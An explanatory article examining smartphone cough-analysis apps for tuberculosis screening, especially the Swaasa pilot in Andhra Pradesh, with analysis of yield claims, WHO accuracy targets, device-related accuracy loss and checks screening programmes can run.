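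Large models trained specifically on health sounds haven't solved the problem either. Zhang and colleagues got disappointing results with OPERA. They also cite Niizumi and colleagues, who found that models trained on AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds, were generally better at respiratory tasks than models trained only on respiratory sounds.

A newer model combines sound with other information and is designed to work equally well on any device. *Device invariant multimodal AI for respiratory diagnosis*, a summary of work by Yang, Liu and colleagues, reports strong results but says the model needs further validation in real-world settings.

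Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models will need different training data and objectives, because the usual ones don't teach a network to separate signs of disease from recording conditions. Recordings of the same cough on several phones could help. Researchers could train a network to give these recordings similar embeddings, even before anyone knows whether the person has tuberculosis.

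## What does this mean for screening where tests and specialists are scarce?

Tuberculosis is curable, but health services did not detect 2.6 million of the roughly 10.8 million people who developed it in 2023, according to WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025). The laboratory tests that confirm the disease cost too much to give to everyone. *AI-enabled tuberculosis screening in a high-burden setting using cough sound analysis* (2025), which reports on research in Zambia, adds that chest X-rays need costly infrastructure and that molecular tests need a good network for transporting samples.

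Asking about symptoms is cheap, but it misses many people with tuberculosis. *Making cough count in tuberculosis care* (Zimmer, Ugarte-Gil and colleagues, 2022) reports that asking about a prolonged cough identifies only 42% of HIV-negative people with the disease. It also cites a review in which only half of health-care providers in India knew that a cough lasting more than two weeks might be tuberculosis. A cough-analysis app could prompt a provider who doesn't know this to order a test. The app needs no X-ray machine, radiologist or sputum, and phones are already common.

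### Six weeks in Andhra Pradesh

One such app, Swaasa, is already in use in India. It combines the sound of a cough with answers to questions about symptoms, and rates a person's risk of tuberculosis as low, medium or high. Between February and April 2026, health workers used it on house-to-house visits around two health centres in Andhra Pradesh. One of them, Panthula Uha, told CNA (*As AI reaches rural India*) that the app picked out people without symptoms, whom her usual questions could have missed.

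In May, Hindustan Times' *Smartphone-based cough diagnosis helps detect potential TB cases in Andhra* reported claims by Salcit Technologies, which makes the smartphone app used in the screening. The company said that health workers had screened close to 8,000 people in six weeks, that the yield was about 15% higher than in conventional field surveys, and that 36% of the people found to have tuberculosis had no symptoms.

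*Prospective field deployment of Swaasa® AI for community-based screening of tuberculosis* (Nammi, Sripada and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reports that the app flagged 780 of 7,879 adults. All 780 had a molecular test, and 11 had tuberculosis. This isn't an independent test, since Salcit's founder co-wrote the paper and company staff accompanied the health workers.

The yield is the share of tested people who have the disease, here 11 of 780, or 1.41%. An earlier programme in the same area found 24 cases in 1,791 tests, or 1.34%. The app's yield was therefore about 5% higher, not 15%. The larger figure may come from averaging the two health centres' percentages without weighting them by size, which gives 1.51% for the app and 1.30% for the earlier programme. Either way, the difference is too small to mean anything, since one fewer case would have put the app's yield below the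 earlier programme's. Nammi and colleagues warn against reading much into the comparison, because the earlier programme also tested people who had come to outpatient clinics.

Health workers using the app found 1.4 cases per 1,000 people screened, compared with 0.9 per 1,000 in the earlier programme. But they also sent 10% of people for a laboratory test instead of 6.5%, and testing more people tends to find more cases.

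The claim about symptoms rests on four cases among the 757 people without symptoms whom the app flagged, so staff ran about 190 laboratory tests for each case. The other seven cases were among the 23 flagged people who had symptoms. WHO recommends that anyone with symptoms of tuberculosis go straight to a diagnostic test, so those seven should not have needed an app. The four are more interesting because questions about symptoms would have missed them. However, testing 757 symptom-free villagers at random would also have found about four cases if 0.5% of such villagers had the disease, and the pilot doesn't show whether the rate was that high.

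Nobody tested the 7,099 people the app cleared. It missed about three people with tuberculosis if it caught 80% of cases, and about 100 if it did no better than chance. The higher figure would require a very high rate of tuberculosis for a general population, but we can't tell from the pilot where between the two the true number falls.

The company also claimed 95% agreement with spirometry, a breathing test used to diagnose the lung disease COPD. Staff gave this test to 160 of the 594 people the app had flagged for COPD, and 151 had abnormal results. They didn't give it to anyone the app had cleared, so the data don't show whether abnormal results were less common in that group.

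### Earlier tests of the same app

Nammi and colleagues report that Swaasa has 80% sensitivity and 65% specificity for tuberculosis, the same figures the founder gave to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. In the villages, the specificity must have been about 90%, because only about a tenth of people without the disease got a false alarm. Villagers may have been healthier than the people in earlier studies, making it easier to rule out tuberculosis. Or the company may have set a stricter threshold for a positive result, which would probably have lowered the sensitivity below 80%.

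The first results were better. In *Development and clinical validation of Swaasa AI platform for screening and prioritization*, Yellapu, Rudraraju and colleagues (2023) reported about 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity. They built the model using coughs from 567 people, about half of whom had tuberculosis. Some of the researchers also worked for the company. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that many evaluations of cough software are done internally by its developers and may be too optimistic.

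Thangakunam, Chandy and colleagues (2026) tested Swaasa on other lung diseases at a hospital in Vellore. *Clinical validation of the Swaasa® artificial intelligence platform using cough sounds* reports that the app flagged 92% of recordings from patients and 19% of those from people without lung disease. But the patients had come to the hospital with respiratory symptoms, the comparison group were relatives without symptoms, and the app takes symptoms as an input. A questionnaire alone could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so these figures don't show that the sound contributed anything.

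MedPath lists a study at Ballabgarh, near Delhi, that may provide a better test of Swaasa. It will measure the app's accuracy for tuberculosis among outpatients who have all been coughing for at least two weeks. Meanwhile, use of the app is spreading. According to The Indian Express' *What's in your cough?* (2026), charities use it for screening in Bihar, and a leading public medical institute is piloting it for COPD in Uttarakhand.

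### Other programmes

Other cough apps are mostly at an earlier stage. TimBre, also from India, had a reported sensitivity of 80%, but Zimmer and colleagues note that the sample included only five people with confirmed tuberculosis, which means it detected four of them. Stop TB Partnership's *AI-Powered Cough Analysis and Monitoring* lists a later external test in which TimBre's sensitivity was 80% to 83%. Mosenda's *Coughs become data in new AI fight against respiratory diseases* reports that researchers at Aga Khan University in Tanzania are developing a cough classifier called Kikohozi.

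The main competitor is software that reads chest X-rays. According to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026), a programme in Delhi's slums used it to screen 168,568 people in nine months. The software flagged 10.9% of them, about the same share as Swaasa did. Of those who then had a molecular test, one in 19 had tuberculosis, compared with one in 71 in Andhra Pradesh. Much of the difference could be because tuberculosis is more common in the slums, so we can't tell from these figures how the two tools would compare in the same place.

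### The target has changed

The World Health Organization's target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity dates from 2014. In August 2025, WHO (2025) announced new targets for three kinds of screening test. The first is accurate enough to use alone. The second is less specific and needs another screening test, such as an X-ray, before the laboratory test. The third misses many cases but raises few false alarms, which could make it useful in remote places if it is cheap and easy to use.

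This table shows how tests that just met each minimum would perform among 10,000 people, 100 of whom have tuberculosis. The last two rows use accuracy figures from the Zambian research for symptom screening and from the company for Swaasa.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | False alarms | Flagged people who have tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 triage target | 90% | 70% | 90 | 2,970 | 2.9% |
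| 2025, used alone | 90% | 80% | 90 | 1,980 | 4.3% |
| 2025, followed by a second screening test | 90% | 60% | 90 | 3,960 | 2.2% |
| 2025, few false alarms | 60% | 98% | 60 | 198 | 23.3% |
| Symptom screening | 71% | 64% | 71 | 3,564 | 2.0% |
| Swaasa | 80% | 65% | 80 | 3,465 | 2.3% |

WHO wanted about 5% of the people sent for a laboratory test to have the disease, because researchers have evaluated those tests in similar populations. If only 1% of the people screened have the disease, the share among those sent for a laboratory test would be well below 5%, even with a screening test that met the 2014 target.

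The new document allows sound as a type of sample and requires a result within 30 minutes for no more than $2 or $3 per test. A phone app could easily meet those requirements. But WHO does not currently recommend cough analysis for screening. The tools it does recommend include symptoms, chest X-rays with or without software, and molecular tests.

(The change has caused some confusion. Chowdary, Ali and colleagues, in *Can We Triage for Pulmonary Tuberculosis from the Sound of a Cough?*, found that only two of 14 recent studies met WHO's benchmarks, but they give the triage target as 65% sensitivity and 98% specificity, which matches neither version.)

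If clinics follow WHO's rule and send people with symptoms straight to a laboratory test, cough apps are left to screen only people without symptoms. This group is important because about half of the tuberculosis that national surveys find is in people who report no symptoms. But most research on cough classifiers has compared people who were already ill, such as the adults with a new or worsening cough in CODA. Where there aren't enough laboratory tests for everyone with a cough, clinics may still want an app to help choose whom to test, which is the use the 2014 target was written for.

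### When a new phone misses more people

Suppose a programme uses an app that meets the 2014 target, and then its supplier switches to a different phone. The new microphone weakens a part of the sound that the model relies on, and sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%. Among 10,000 people, the app now misses 30 cases instead of 10. Health workers can't hear the cause because the coughs sound the same to them.

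The programme's records would hardly change either:

| | Old phone | New phone |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 3,060 | 3,040 |
| Flagged people who have tuberculosis | 90 (2.9%) | 70 (2.3%) |
| Cleared people who have tuberculosis | 10 of 6,940 | 30 of 6,960 |

If the programme could afford 500 laboratory tests, it would expect to find about 15 cases with the old phone and 12 with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would need to run roughly 5,000 tests, and so to screen about 17,000 people, to have a good chance of noticing the problem. The 20 extra people with tuberculosis whom the app cleared would not appear in the records unless they came back later.

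This could happen anywhere, but it is more likely where health workers use whatever phones they have and replace them at different times. Nammi and colleagues describe Swaasa's audio processing as "device-agnostic" but give no results by phone model. Thangakunam and colleagues explain that the app reduces noise differently on phones with one microphone than on phones with several. Two health workers could therefore record the same cough and send the model differently processed sounds. Homes and outdoor clinics are also noisier and more varied than the rooms where researchers usually record coughs.

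Prevalence also differs between studies and screening. Chowdary and colleagues found that in most cough datasets, between 30% and 60% of people had tuberculosis. With a test that has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, two out of three alarms are correct if 40% of the people tested have tuberculosis, but only one in 34 is correct if 1% have it. Staff who know the app from a published study might expect most people it flags to be ill, and then stop trusting it when very few are.

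### Is an imperfect app better than nothing?

Supporters can reasonably argue that the alternative is often no screening. An app that finds 70 of 100 cases is worse than one that finds 90, but without either, all 100 people have to wait until they are ill enough to seek care, and some will infect others in the meantime.

This argument is strongest when a programme has enough laboratory tests for everyone the app flags. When tests are scarce, the app helps only if it directs them to people who are more likely to have the disease. With 500 tests for the 10,000 people in the example, a programme would find about five cases if it chose people at random. It would find about 10 if it chose from those with a positive symptom screen, and about 11 if it chose from those flagged by Swaasa, assuming the published figures hold in the villages. With an app that met the 2014 target, it would find about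 15. With the best competition model, it would find about six if the model were as accurate as it was in Lima.

An app can also cause harm. Someone with tuberculosis may wait longer to see a doctor if the app wrongly clears her. False alarms worry people, take up their time, and use up laboratory tests that could have gone to patients with obvious symptoms. Health workers' time is also limited. CNA reports that India's roughly one million community health workers are each expected to serve about 1,000 people, and already handle maternal health, immunisation and household records.

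Researchers could test whether the app is worth using by randomly assigning villages to screening with the app or with the usual questions, and giving both groups the same number of visits and laboratory tests. They would count how many people in each group started treatment for confirmed tuberculosis. If the true rates matched the 1.4 and 0.9 cases per 1,000 seen in Andhra Pradesh, they would need about 64,000 people in each group, and more to allow for differences between villages. The Delhi programme screened more people than that in nine months.

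A smaller study could test accuracy by giving everyone a laboratory test, whatever the app's result. Biché, Kayondo and colleagues used this design for an app that counts coughs over 48 hours (*Evaluating smartphone-based cough frequency monitoring for tuberculosis screening and triage in Uganda*, 2026). A study of Swaasa should also test how accurate the questionnaire is without the sound. If it is as accurate alone as with the sound, health workers can just ask the questions.

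### Checks a programme can make

Before using an app, a programme can test it with its own staff and phones, in the places where they will work. To estimate sensitivity, it needs to record people with tuberculosis. If the app detects 90 out of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 95%. At 1% prevalence, finding 100 cases would mean testing 10,000 people, so it makes more sense to record newly diagnosed patients at a clinic, before treatment changes their cough. These patients may be sicker than the people screening would find, so the estimate will probably be too high. The programme can estimate specificity from a few hundred people in the villages it plans to screen.

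A screening programme also has to choose a threshold for each site. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes how a project in Manila did this with X-ray software. Staff began with a threshold of 25, to match the 35% of people that radiologists had been referring for a laboratory test. Two weeks later referrals had risen to 37.5%, so they raised the threshold to 28. After eight more months they raised it to 32, and referrals fell below 25%. The share of screened people with confirmed tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%, possibly in part because some people with tuberculosis now scored below the threshold.

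A cough programme could monitor referrals in the same way, separately for each phone model. If a new phone raises or lowers everyone's score, the share of people flagged will change within days. But this monitoring wouldn't reveal the problem in the example, where the share barely moved. And if a phone makes recordings of patients and healthy people more alike, adjusting the threshold can restore the normal referral rate without restoring the app's accuracy.

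Testing a random sample of the people the app clears would reveal missed cases directly, but it takes many tests. In the example, 2,000 tests of cleared people would find about three cases with the old phone and nine with the new one. The programme already needs about 3,000 tests for the people it flags, so this would increase its testing by about two-thirds. A smaller sample is still worthwhile because it could expose a much worse failure, such as an app that flags people more or less at random.

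A far cheaper way to check a new phone is to record the same coughs on it and the old phone before switching. If 100 patients with tuberculosis coughed into both, and the app flagged 90 on the old phone but only 70 on the new one, staff would see that the app misses 20 more patients on the new phone. They should also include people without tuberculosis, to check whether the new phone causes more false alarms.

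The programme can check a new version of the app by running stored recordings from people with known test results through the old and new versions and comparing the scores. An operating system update can change how the phone processes sound, so checking one requires new recordings. Both checks are possible only if staff log the phone model, operating system and app version with every cough.

### Licences and reporting standards

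Swaasa is licensed for sale in India as a Class B medical device, the second lowest of four risk classes. Hindustan Times also lists certificates for information security, quality management and software development. In its document, WHO asks for similar standards in quality management, risk management and software. Such standards are useful, but they cover how a company develops and maintains its product, not how many people with tuberculosis the product detects when it runs on a particular phone.

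Two 2025 guidelines cover the research itself. STARD-AI lists what researchers should report when they test an AI diagnostic tool's accuracy, including details of the data and possible bias. PROBAST+AI helps reviewers judge whether a study of a prediction model is likely to be biased and whether it applies to the people they care about. Thangakunam and colleagues followed the older STARD checklist from 2015, which predates most medical AI. Completing a checklist wouldn't have fixed the problem with comparing patients who had symptoms to relatives who didn't, but a PROBAST+AI review should identify it, because the review covers how researchers chose the participants.

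Neither guideline is a law or requires anyone to repeat a test after the phones change. A health department can require repeat testing in its contract with the supplier. Andhra Pradesh already attached conditions on data sharing and confidentiality to its permission for the pilot. It could also require the company to give notice before each software update, hand over the scores for every phone model, and pay for laboratory tests on a sample of the people its app clears.
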